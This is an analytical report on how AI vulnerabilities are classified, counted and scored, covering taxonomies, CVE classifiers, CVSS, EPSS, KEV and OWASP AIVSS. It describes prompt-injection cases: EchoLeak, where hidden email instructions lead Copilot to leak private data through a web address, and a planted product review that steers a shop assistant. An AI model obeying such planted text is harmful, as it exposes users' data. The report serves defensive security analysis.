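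MITRE ATLAS groups findings by what the attacker does. It lists techniques, such as prompt injection or the poisoning of training data, under the aims they serve, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it. Pispa and Halunen, in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (2024), object that one vulnerability can enable several attacks, so an analyst must either list it under each attack or pick one arbitrarily. They also find ATLAS too detailed to show at a glance which parts of an AI system are weak. They acknowledge that ATLAS was meant as a framework for attacks, not a list of vulnerabilities. The overlap does little harm for that purpose, because a security team deciding which attacks to rehearse needs to see every technique that a flaw makes possible.

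AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes an effect view for auditors and a lifecycle view for developers. The effect view sorts failures into security, ethics and performance, each with categories and subcategories. The lifecycle view has six stages: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment. AVID is therefore the only one of the four schemes with a full set of categories for the unintentional failures included in its broad definition of a vulnerability.

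The last of AVID's six stages is deployment, so it has no stage for operation, maintenance or retraining. Pispa and Halunen's main criticism is that AVID has no place for problems that arise after deployment, such as a camera that slowly degrades and feeds the model worse pictures. They slightly overstate the gap by saying that AVID covers only a model's development, since it also includes deployment. They also doubt that some of AVID's categories describe vulnerabilities, and ask what the vulnerability is when the only problem is that a system cannot explain its decisions.

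The RAND framework of July 2026 starts from how a generative AI system is built. Alhajjar and colleagues divide the system into components, from the training data and tokenisation (splitting text into the units that a model processes) through the transformer layers, where the model does its calculations, to the user interfaces. They derive their 31 classes by examining how vulnerabilities arise in each component. They contrast this approach with attack taxonomies, which start from the adversary.

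Sorting by component helps explain why many of the classes are only partly patchable. Alhajjar and colleagues trace them to the composition of the data, the statistical way models learn, and trade-offs in what developers train a model to do. For example, training a model to follow instructions closely makes it more useful, but may also make it more likely to obey a sentence planted in a review. Removing the weakness completely would mean giving up some usefulness. Alhajjar and colleagues compare such weaknesses to architectural ones in conventional computing and recommend managing them through restrictions and monitoring.

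The framework does not specify when a weakness in one of these classes should get its own record. Alhajjar and colleagues want AI vulnerabilities included in the global standards, but they also recommend establishing criteria for cataloguing them, so those criteria are still needed.

### The same two flaws in four schemes

The differences between the schemes are clearest when an analyst applies all of them to the same flaws. CVE-2026-22778 is a memory flaw in vLLM, an open-source server program that runs language models for many users at once. If an attacker sends a malformed image, the server returns an error message that contains a memory address. The attacker can use this address to exploit an overflow in an image-decoding library and run programs on the server. EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, is a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails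 and documents. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks a question, Copilot may retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into a web address that the user's browser opens automatically.

| Scheme | vLLM memory flaw | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| CWE (the flaw) | CWE-209, error message containing sensitive information; CWE-122, heap overflow | CWE-1427, improper treatment of input to a prompt; CWE-1426, improper validation of a model's output |
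| MITRE ATLAS (the attack) | Exploitation of a public-facing application | Indirect prompt injection; data leakage from a language model |
| AVID (the harm and the stage) | Security; deployment | Security; deployment |
| RAND (the component) | Deployment interface, as the closest fit | Context window, retrieval pipeline and prompt boundary |

Other codes are defensible. For example, a supplier could file EchoLeak under CWE-74, the general type for injection, and an analyst who searches for CWE-1427 would miss it.

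AVID's top level puts the vLLM flaw and EchoLeak in the same category, although the first is a programming error that an update removes and the second comes from the way language models read text. AVID's subcategories can separate them, but a chart of its main domains would not. Pispa and Halunen's taxonomy avoids this problem by leaving security out of its list of affected attributes, because every security vulnerability affects security by definition. It uses seven narrower attributes instead: accuracy, fairness, privacy, reliability, resiliency, robustness and safety. EchoLeak would then count mainly as a privacy flaw. The vLLM flaw could go under several attributes, since somebody who controls the server can do almost anything to the model.

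The CWE describes the vLLM flaw precisely. RAND's framework adds less here, because the flaw would be just as serious on a server with no language model. The framework is more useful for EchoLeak. CWE-1427 classifies that flaw as improper neutralisation, which wrongly implies that a careful programmer could have neutralised the email properly. RAND's components identify where the problem arises, and RAND's warning about partial patches applies, because Microsoft's fix on its own servers closed this route but left the underlying weakness in the model.

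ATLAS describes EchoLeak well but captures little of what is distinctive about the other case, because attackers have always exploited public-facing applications. A team that defends AI servers should still record the technique. If a large share of attacks on AI companies use it, spending on ordinary server security may do more good than spending on prompt filters.

The affected component is uncertain too. The overflow behind the vLLM flaw is in a library that other programs also use, while the leaked address comes from vLLM. An analyst could count one flaw in vLLM, one in the library, or one in each. The vLLM flaw also fits two phases of Pispa and Halunen's lifecycle, where faulty or poisoned libraries belong to the development phase and attacks through a system's normal inputs belong to the deployment phase.

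None of the codes in the table shows what the attacker needs to start with, how often the attack succeeds, or whether customers have to do anything. These are large gaps for EchoLeak. Anyone who knew an employee's email address could attempt the attack, the employee did not have to click on anything, and customers had no update to install. Pispa and Halunen also measure control on a seven-step scale, from an AI system that works correctly to one that does what the attacker wants outside its intended bounds. The scale is hard to apply to assistants because they have wide permissions. Copilot was allowed to read the documents and write an answer, so it is debatable whether it ever left its bounds.

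Researchers have tried to reduce the number of classification schemes by merging them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' bug bounty and disclosure policies, merges categories from 11 survey papers on attacks and vulnerabilities into six. Two more papers added nothing new, and three researchers then reviewed the result together and checked it against a larger body of technical papers. They excluded papers on finding vulnerabilities with AI, which keeps AI-found vulnerabilities out of the scheme. Having so few categories makes counts steadier, because each category is large and coders have fewer boundaries to argue about, but an analyst may not notice when attackers switch techniques within a category. The merged scheme also reflects the interests of the academics who wrote the surveys.

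No classification scheme is generally accepted. In March 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* described the existing efforts, including AVID and ATLAS, as incomplete or inconsistent. For trend analysis, the practical approach is to store each scheme's codes in a separate column and never translate automatically between schemes. The analyst can then use CWE types to tell developers which mistakes to stop making, and ATLAS techniques to plan tests of the defences.

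### Machine classification of CVE records

At two minutes a record, one person would need about 1,600 hours, or 200 working days, to decide by hand which of a year's 48,000 CVE records concern AI. Researchers therefore narrow the task or automate it.

The simplest way to narrow vulnerability records to AI systems is to start from a list of products. In *An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes*, Moia, Meneses and Sanz chose 93 libraries related to large language models and collected the 719 CVE records published for them from 2019 to 2024. More than 37% of the libraries had at least one record. With this method, nobody has to guess from a two-sentence description whether a flaw concerns AI. But it counts every flaw in a listed library, even those unrelated to a model, and misses flaws in unlisted products. The list also goes out of date quickly because developers publish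 new agent tools every month.

In the study presented at the AISec workshop in October 2025, Maugeri uses language-model agents to read the records instead. The agents follow an actor-critic pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another looks for faults in it, so that the answer can be revised before it becomes final. The categories are "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" for traditional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on, and "Adversarial AI" for flaws that enable attacks on the AI itself. By these definitions, the vLLM flaw would be classified as "AI Supply Chain" and EchoLeak as "Adversarial AI".

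The agents classified roughly 2,000 of about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 (1.57%) as relevant to AI. About 1.05% of all records were in the supply-chain category and 0.52% in the adversarial category. Two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore describe the kind of mistake that programmers made long before language models existed. Records with adversarial implications became more numerous from 2024. The totals depend heavily on the definition and the period. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, for example, counts more than 6,000 AI vulnerabilities since 2018.

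The agents also sorted the adversarial records by NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which separates predictive from generative AI and then divides attacks by the attacker's objective, such as disrupting availability or breaching privacy. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticises the overlaps between its categories. Model poisoning, for instance, has three identifiers, depending on the kind of system and the objective. A classifier that must choose one could split similar cases across three rows of a table, and each row would understate how common the attack is.

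Maugeri found that some of NIST's categories hardly occur in the CVE list and asks for more research on them and more detailed reporting. The low counts don't show that attackers rarely use those methods. If somebody copies a model through repeated queries, there may be no faulty product version to name in a record, and the supplier may regard the copying as misuse of its service rather than a vulnerability. Short descriptions can also lower the counts, because a classifier cannot recognise a technique that the record's author left out. Maugeri suggests also giving future classifiers the full text of advisories and the related CWE entries.

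A critic agent can catch careless answers, but its approval does not validate the classification. If both agents read the same vague description and apply the same wrong definition of AI, they will agree on the wrong category. Validation requires people to classify a random sample of records without seeing the classifier's answers. The analyst can then use this sample to calculate the classifier's sensitivity (the share of AI records it finds) and specificity (the share of non-AI records it correctly leaves out).

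Maugeri's abstract reports the shares but not these two rates. Even if every flagged record were a mistake, the agents would have wrongly flagged only 1.57% of the list, so their specificity was at least 98.4%. But a false-positive rate of just 0.5% would account for more than 600 of the 2,000 flagged records, nearly a third.

### How to correct for classifier error

Small error rates matter because AI records are rare. Suppose a year's list has 48,164 records and 2,130 of them concern AI, the number that FoxxeLabs' *AI Vulnerabilities Surge as Langflow Exploit Weaponized Within 20 Hours* gives for 2025. A classifier with a specificity of 95% wrongly flags 5% of the other 46,034 records, or about 2,300. Even if it also finds every AI record, more than half of the records it flags don't concern AI.

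A more realistic classifier also misses some cases. With a sensitivity of 90%, it finds 1,917 of the 2,130, and together with the false cases it flags about 4,219 records, or 8.76% of the list. The true share is 4.42%. The observed share is made up of two parts:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

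true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0876 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0376 / 0.85, which recovers the 4.42%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the two rates. If the specificity is 95% but the analyst believes it is 96%, the formula gives about 2,670 AI records instead of 2,130. If the analyst believes it is 94%, the formula gives about 1,580. An error of one percentage point therefore changes the estimate by roughly a quarter, which is more than many of the yearly changes an analyst might want to detect. Estimating a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence, would require checking about 1,800 non-AI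 records by hand.

The formula can give a negative true share, such as about −2% with the same assumed rates and an observed share of 3%. The assumed specificity must then be wrong for that set of records, perhaps because the analyst measured it on records from a different year. Descriptions change as vendors add chatbots to more ordinary products or put "AI" in the products' names, so each period needs its own sample.

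Uncorrected false positives can also make growth look smaller than it is. If the true number of AI records doubled from 1,065 to 2,130 while the rest of the list stayed the same, the classifier in the example would flag about 3,260 records in the earlier year and 4,219 in the later one, and the analyst would report a rise of 29%.

The formula can correct a share, but it can't show which of the 4,219 flagged records are false positives. When the records themselves are needed, it is better to have people read all the flagged ones. At two minutes each, this takes about 140 hours, compared with 1,600 for reading every record, and it removes the false positives that the readers correctly identify. It doesn't find the 213 AI records that the classifier missed. These are scattered among nearly 44,000 unflagged records, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about five, too few to estimate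 sensitivity reliably. An analyst is likely to find more by sampling more heavily from records that mention known AI libraries, as long as the calculation gives those records correspondingly less weight.

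## How are severity and the likelihood of attack scored?

Two records in the same class can differ greatly in importance. One may describe a chatbot that sometimes reveals its instructions, and the other a flaw that criminals are already using to take over servers. To tell such cases apart, analysts use a severity score (CVSS), an estimate of the likelihood of exploitation (EPSS) and a list of flaws that attackers have already used (the KEV catalogue). All three were designed for ordinary software and have gaps when applied to AI.

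### How CVSS turns answers into a number

A CVSS score is calculated from a vector, a string of abbreviations that records an analyst's answers to a fixed set of questions. Version 3.1 has eight questions. Four concern access and difficulty: where the attacker must be (attack vector, AV), whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (attack complexity, AC), what account the attacker needs (privileges required, PR) and whether a user has to do something (user interaction, UI). Scope (S) records whether the damage spreads beyond the component with the flaw. The last three rate the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none, low or high.

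*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, includes vectors for several attacks. One is AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:H. The attacker works over a network and needs no account or help from a user, but the attack is difficult. The attack reveals no data, seriously damages integrity and availability, and stays within the vulnerable component.

Each answer has a fixed weight. For access and difficulty, the weights here are 0.85 for a network attack, 0.44 for high complexity, and 0.85 each for needing no account and no user:

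exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.2

A high loss has a weight of 0.56 and no loss has a weight of 0:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 5.2

The two parts add up to 7.398, which CVSS rounds up to 7.4. That score is "High", which covers 7.0 to 8.9. "Medium" starts at 4.0 and "Critical" at 9.0.

The formula is fixed, but analysts use judgement in choosing the answers that go into it. If the analyst had rated the complexity as low, with a weight of 0.77, the same attack would have scored 9.1, which is critical. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models score bug reports, points out that one misread answer can move a flaw to another severity level.

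### Where CVSS fits AI systems badly

Attack complexity is hard to judge when an attack works only some of the time. In the furniture shop's case, anybody can post the malicious review, a customer has to ask a question, and the loss of confidentiality is high. The review succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts. An analyst who thinks complexity is low because posting reviews is easy will get a score of 6.5, while one who thinks it is high because the attacker can't control the model's response will get 5.3. CVSS has no field for the success rate, so the score would be the same at 1% as at 15%.

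The score also depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If it can only write a strange answer, which counts as a small loss of integrity, the flaw scores 4.3 with low attack complexity. Permission to email order histories raises the score to 6.5, and permission to change and delete orders as well would raise it to 8.8, although the model is equally easy to fool in each case. The shop can use CVSS's environmental metrics to adjust the score to its own installation, but the vendor has to publish one base score for all its customers.

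When a flaw has no score, some analysts borrow one from a similar flaw. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) estimates the risk of prompt injection in a clinical assistant from existing CVE records for other products. The borrowed score reflects the harm possible in those products, which may be much less serious than a change to a patient's treatment.

Two studies suggest that CVSS, a standard system for scoring severity, fits attacks on AI systems poorly. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other systems, and the scores hardly differed between jailbreaks, prompt injection and model extraction. Language models proposed the ratings and people checked them, so some of the uniformity may come from the raters. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), skills (add-ons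 for agents) that exposed data averaged only 1.84 on CVSS 4.0, although a language model acting as judge called them suspicious. The judge may be wrong. The disagreement shows that the two methods measure different things, but it doesn't establish which is closer to the real harm.

A CVSS score in a CVE record describes the versions listed there, but a company can change a hosted model every week under the same name. If the review's success rate falls from 15% to 2% after such a change, there may be no new version to rescore and no fixed version to show when the flaw ended.

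### The OWASP scoring system for agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that adds an agent's capabilities to the CVSS score. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1:

- how far the agent acts without human approval, and how powerful its tools are
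- whether natural language controls its actions, and how much it relies on its surroundings
- how unpredictable its behaviour is, and how hard its decisions are to trace
- whether it keeps a memory, and whether it can change its identity or permissions
- whether it works with other agents, and whether it can modify itself

The ratings determine how much of the gap between the CVSS 4.0 score and 10 the assessor adds:

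AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed description exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no protection to 0.67 for strong protection. In one of OWASP's examples, an employee poisons the database from which a public relations agent retrieves information. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the agent's capabilities add 3.1 points, for a final score of 8.9.

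This approach handles permissions better than CVSS alone because the same flaw scores higher in a more powerful agent. Assessors can also use it to see when restricting the agent would help more than repairing the code. It does not solve the problem of success rates, because unpredictable behaviour always raises the score. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts on an erratic agent can therefore score higher than one that works every time on a predictable agent.

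The formula also pushes scores together near the top. In OWASP's examples for its first six risks, the CVSS scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but the final scores range only from 8.9 to 10.0. OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not equal distances, and tells users not to average them. Yet the formula itself adds ten ratings as if they were evenly spaced and equally important. OWASP also calls the CVSS score the floor of the final score, but strong mitigation can push the final score below it. The example that starts at 9.4 would then end at 6.6.

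The examples are invented scenarios, so they illustrate the method but don't test it against real attacks. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from organisations that use the system. Scorers could also disagree about how to apply the rubric. For example, the public relations agent gets the full mark for self-modification because it retrieves poisoned text, although the rubric reserves that mark for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. With a zero for that factor, the example would score 8.4.

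Outside users have also applied earlier versions of AIVSS. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the factors. A threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 received an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies a factor sum of about 4. With the same inputs, version 0.8 would give 9.3. AIVSS scores are therefore almost useless for comparison without their version numbers.

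### What EPSS predicts, and how well

An EPSS score estimates the probability that an attempt to exploit a CVE will be observed anywhere in the world in the next 30 days. A score of 90% therefore does not mean that the furniture shop has a 90% chance of being attacked.

The EPSS model's inputs include the vendor, the age of the flaw, keywords from its description, its CVSS answers, online mentions and public attack code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). In training, the model learns how this information relates to later attacks. Evidence of attacks comes from decoy computers, intrusion detection systems and software on protected machines, according to FIRST's description of the model, reproduced by ThreatCluster. These sensors record attempts, whether or not they succeed. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of exploitation for about 12,000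 CVEs a month.

This evidence probably suits some AI flaws better than others. A malformed image sent to a vLLM server can leave a pattern that a sensor recognises, but an email that asks an assistant in plain English to collect confidential documents may look like any other email. If sensors miss such attacks, EPSS will underestimate them, but outsiders cannot easily check this because FIRST doesn't publish the underlying data, model or code.

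To measure accuracy, the developers train the model on 12 months of data and test it on the following two months. They report effort (the share of all vulnerabilities that a rule selects), coverage (the share of all exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects), and efficiency (the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers try to exploit). FIRST's example uses 139,473 CVEs with CVSS 3.x scores, of which 3,852 showed exploitation activity in October 2023.

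| Rule | CVEs selected | Exploited CVEs caught | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 80,024 | 3,166 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or higher | 3,735 | 2,435 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

EPSS misses more exploited flaws at this threshold, but it selects less than a twentieth as many CVEs. Version 5, released on 15 June 2026, improved the ranking further. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on data for which version 4 scored 0.514, where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. All these figures come from the developers. They also use their own data to determine which flaws count as exploited, so attacks their sensors miss do not lower the measured accuracy.

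The EPSS model scores only published CVEs, and its training data link both descriptions and observed attacks to CVE identifiers. A jailbreak, or a flaw that a company quietly repairs on its own servers, therefore has no score, however often attackers use it. An identifier that is public but has no record in the CVE list also gets no score. Empirical Security found at least 1,983 such identifiers as of 5 October 2026. Analysts should not enter a missing score as zero, because it means that nobody made an estimate.

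### What puts a flaw in the KEV catalogue

CISA lists a flaw in the KEV catalogue if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and clear guidance on what to do about it. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* quotes CISA's description of active exploitation as somebody running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Scanning, security research and working demonstrations do not count. This standard is stricter than EPSS's, because EPSS sensors may record a scan as an exploitation attempt.

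Two of these conditions could keep AI flaws out of the catalogue. Attackers can use prompt injection to steal data without running any malicious code, because the assistant uses functions it already has. Clear guidance may also be hard to give when developers can only partly fix a weakness. CISA may interpret both conditions generously, but an AI flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it.

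A listing date is also a poor guide to when attacks began. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes CVE-2025-68613, which was published on 19 December 2025. Its EPSS score was 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after 30 days, and CISA added it to the catalogue on 11 March 2026. An analyst who counts by listing date would place it in the first quarter of 2026, even if attacks began in 2025.

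Martinuz and Ceravolo also tested whether CVSS or EPSS better predicts which CVEs CISA will later list. They ranked 38,368 CVEs from 2025 by their scores 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% under each system. CISA listed 40 of the 38,368 in the following 180 days. The EPSS selection included 16 of those 40, and the CVSS selection included 5. In the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS selection included 4 of 11 listed CVEs, and the EPSS selection included 3. These counts are too small to show which system is better, and both systems missed more than half of the later listings in each period.

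Many of the CVSS selections depended on a tie-breaking rule. In the 2025 group, 3,743 CVEs tied at 9.8, and publication time decided which of them filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. A different choice among the tied CVEs could have raised the CVSS result from 5 to 9, still well short of 16. In the 2026 group, a different choice could have reversed the order of the two systems.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

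None of these scores includes a measured success rate, although a low rate may give little protection. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100, and just over 95% after 299. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 may therefore be good enough for an attacker who can send emails almost for free.

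The attempts are often not independent. A model with fixed settings may give the same answer each time it receives the same text, so 100 identical attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. If a shared filter detects the first malicious email, it will probably detect the other 99. Installations may also differ. Suppose the attack always fails against half of them and succeeds in 2% of attempts against the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds against a randomly chosen installation is only 43%.

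An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the wording may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. A defender can counter this by blocking the account after a few failures. The formula then applies only to attempts made before the block, unless the attacker opens another account.

Besides the text of the attack, the number of trials and the success rate, a test report must therefore state:

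- separate results for each wording and each installation, and what counted as a success
- whether the tester repeated the same text or adapted it
- the model version or test date, its settings, and whether each attempt began a new conversation
- the filters, the tools and permissions of the assistant, and any limit on repeated attempts

Some tests remove the randomness in a model's responses. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) replay fixed attack texts to check whether a repair works. This is sensible for testing the code around a model, because a chance refusal cannot make a bad repair look good. But it does not estimate how often the model would produce the harmful output in normal use. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend evaluation methods that reflect this variation in outcomes.

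### Reading the scores over time

For a trend analyst, the scores answer different questions, and a rise in one need not appear in the others.

| Measure | What a change can indicate | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Analysts are recording flaws with worse technical consequences | Attacks are becoming more common |
| OWASP AIVSS | Assessors are finding flaws in more powerful agents | The risk has grown by a particular amount |
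| EPSS | The model expects more attempts against known CVEs | Attacks are succeeding, or flaws without CVE records are safe |
| KEV listings | CISA has confirmed more exploited flaws | When the attacks began, or how many there were |
| Measured success rate | A particular attack works more or less often under the same conditions | Criminals are using it |

A change in the share of CVEs without scores can create an apparent trend in severity. Among the CVEs that Martinuz and Ceravolo examined, 17.6% of those from 2025 had no usable CVSS 3.x score 30 days after publication, compared with 8.0% of those from the first quarter of 2026. If a tenth of all flaws were critical in both periods and the gaps affected every severity level equally, the number of flaws scored as critical per 10,000 records would still rise from 824 to 920, or by nearly 12%. An analyst should publish the share of unscored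 records beside every severity count and check whether that share differs between AI software and other software.

The severity score also depends on which organisation assigns it. In both periods, about 60% of the CVEs had a score from a supplier or another provider instead of the NVD. For CVE-2025-68613, the score in use after a week was 9.9, from such a provider, and the NVD's score of 8.8 was available by day 30. A chart that switched to the NVD score would show one fewer critical flaw. NIST stopped routinely adding a second score in April 2026, so the mix of scorers has also changed.

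A new CVSS version breaks the series of scores more obviously. Version 4.0 replaces the scope metric with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and the systems beyond it. OWASP warns against using the older scores in its own formula because the two structures are not directly comparable. Analysts should store the full vector and version with each score and plot each version separately. Records scored in both versions can show how large the break is, although suppliers that provide both scores may not be typical.

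EPSS scores can jump overnight when the developers replace the model. Version 5 also recalibrated the probabilities, so the number of AI flaws above a 10% threshold may have changed on 15 June 2026 without any change in attackers' behaviour. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) recommends recording the model version and date with every score. FIRST archives the daily scores, so an analyst can compare the same CVEs on 14 and 15 June and attribute a sudden shift across most of them to the new model.

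## What do the records of AI vulnerabilities show so far?

The most detailed public count of AI vulnerabilities comes from Trend Micro, which published it under its TrendAI brand. The company sells security products, so it benefits when readers believe the danger is growing. This incentive is no reason to reject its figures, but its conclusions need checking against its own tables because the two don't match in several places.

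### Trend Micro's count, 2018 to 2025

Trend Micro filtered a database of 330,239 CVE records by keyword to find those that might concern AI. It then used a language model to check each match, assign a confidence score, and sort the vulnerabilities into eight categories. This process found 6,086 AI vulnerabilities disclosed from 2018 to 2025. The yearly totals for all software in that period add up to 224,808, so about 105,000 of the database's records must come from other years.

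| Year | All CVE records | AI vulnerabilities | AI share | AI vulnerabilities with a high or critical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18,672 | 178 | 0.95% | 1 |
| 2019 | 19,200 | 201 | 1.05% | 3 |
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | 0.98% | 20 |
| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 2.42% | 125 |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 2.15% | 134 |
| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 2.36% | 185 |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 3.87% | 484 |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 4.42% | 641 |

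The yearly number of AI vulnerabilities grew twelvefold over this period, while the number of all CVE records grew 2.6-fold. The growth came in two jumps, in 2021 and 2024. Trend Micro attributes the first to Google's audit of TensorFlow. In the second, the count more than doubled.

The number of AI vulnerabilities in the CVE list rose by 34.6% in 2025, about twice the 17.9% rise for all software. Growth was slower than the year before, although Trend Micro calls it "sustained acceleration". Its table shows that the count rose by 891 in 2024 and by 547 in 2025, while the AI share of the list rose by about 1.5 percentage points in 2024 and by 0.55 in 2025.

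The method probably produces both false positives and false negatives. The language model can remove records that the keyword filter selected by mistake, but it can't recover an AI record that contains none of the keywords. Trend Micro does not report the sensitivity or specificity of the process, so nobody outside the company can apply the correction for classifier error.

Trend Micro's category figures probably contain a mistake. They include 102 vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, with 95 from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven would have to date from 2018 to 2023, but Anthropic didn't introduce the protocol until November 2024. The classifier may have mislabeled another product with the initials MCP.

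### Half of the records concern hardware

| Category | AI vulnerabilities, 2018–2025 | Share of the 6,086 | Change from 2024 to 2025 | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% | +21.6% | 18.0% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | +52.2% | 32.9% |
| Language-model tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | +80.4% | 45.1% |
| AI model security | 876 | 14.4% | +76.1% | 40.3% |
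| AI data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% | −11.4% | 27.0% |
| Agentic AI | 363 | 6.0% | +255.4% | 40.5% |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% | +100% | 46.5% |
| MCP servers | 102 | 1.7% | From 0 to 95 | 38.2% |

The categories overlap. A flaw in an MCP server that gives an agent its tools could count under MCP servers, agentic AI and language-model tools at once. The category counts therefore add up to 8,204, and the percentages to about 135%. For the same reason, an analyst can't add the yearly increases of two categories to get their combined contribution.

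More than half of the records concern graphics processors and related hardware. This category includes NVIDIA's drivers, so it may cover flaws on computers used only for gaming. Excluding the category leaves 2,959 AI vulnerabilities. Analysts who protect data centres with rented processors need the driver records, though those who study chatbots and agents may reasonably leave them out.

Trend Micro's figures put the AI share of records from 2021 to 2025 at 3.3%, while Maugeri's count puts it at 1.57%. The hardware category may also explain much of this gap. If hardware made up half of the AI records in those years too, excluding it would bring Trend Micro's share close to Maugeri's. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the match may be partly coincidence.

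The name "AI model security" is misleading because the category covers the software that serves and validates models. The CVE list omits most weaknesses in the models themselves, so Trend Micro had few to find.

The smallest categories grew fastest in percentage terms. Records for agentic AI rose from 74 to 263, but this increase of 189 is smaller than the 337 records added for language-model tools. Trend Micro concludes from the shift towards applications that attackers are following AI into production. The records can't support this conclusion because they cover reported flaws, not attacks. The same shift would appear if researchers had moved on to newer software.

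### What the missing data does to the severity figures

Only 3,257 of the 6,086 records have a severity score. Of these, 360 are critical, 1,233 high, 1,397 medium and 267 low. The critical and high groups together make 1,593 severe vulnerabilities, or 48.9% of the scored records and 26.2% of all records. Trend Micro confuses the two percentages once by writing that 26.2% of the scored vulnerabilities are severe.

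The true share of severe vulnerabilities in the dataset is between 26.2%, if none of the 2,829 unscored records are severe, and 72.7%, if all of them are. The 48.9% figure holds for the whole dataset only if the unscored records resemble the scored ones. They may not, because the dataset uses CVSS version 3 scores, so flaws with only a version 4.0 score are probably among the unscored.

The same problem affects the comparison of categories. The 46.5% for the AI supply chain is 53 of all 114 records, scored or not, and the 38.2% for MCP servers is 39 of all 102. The other categories' percentages seem to be calculated the same way, since none reaches the overall figure of 48.9% for scored records. A category can therefore rank low because its flaws are mild or because many of them have no score. Trend Micro describes hardware, at 18%, as a mature area with less severe flaws, but without the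 number of scored hardware records, readers can't tell whether milder flaws or missing scores explain the low figure.

Missing scores probably distort the long-term trend as well. Trend Micro reports that severe AI vulnerabilities rose from 20 in 2020 to 641 in 2025, and attributes part of the rise to flaws being "genuinely more dangerous". But only one of the 178 records from 2018 counts as severe, even though hardware flaws dominated that year and a driver flaw that lets an ordinary user take over the computer often scores above 7. That low count is more likely due to missing scores in the early years than to unusually harmless software.

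Recorded AI vulnerabilities have shown no sign of becoming more severe overall in the last two years. Severe flaws made up 30.6% of AI records in 2024 and 30.1% in 2025, and the number of critical flaws fell from 141 to 124.

Even fewer vulnerabilities, only 664 (11%), have a recorded weakness type. The most common type is cross-site scripting (62 records), in which an attacker makes a website run a script in another visitor's browser. The next most common are code injection (45), unsafe deserialisation (38) and operating-system command injection (35). Unsafe deserialisation includes loading a tampered pickle file.

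These 664 records can't be a fair sample of the whole dataset. Hardware accounts for half of the dataset, and Trend Micro describes hardware flaws as mainly memory-handling errors, yet the only memory-related type in the top ten is integer overflow, in tenth place with 19 records. The ranking better reflects web-facing AI tools than AI vulnerabilities in general. Patterns are clearer within single categories, such as MCP servers, where more than 60% of the flaws involve command or code injection.

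### Familiar flaws in AI packages

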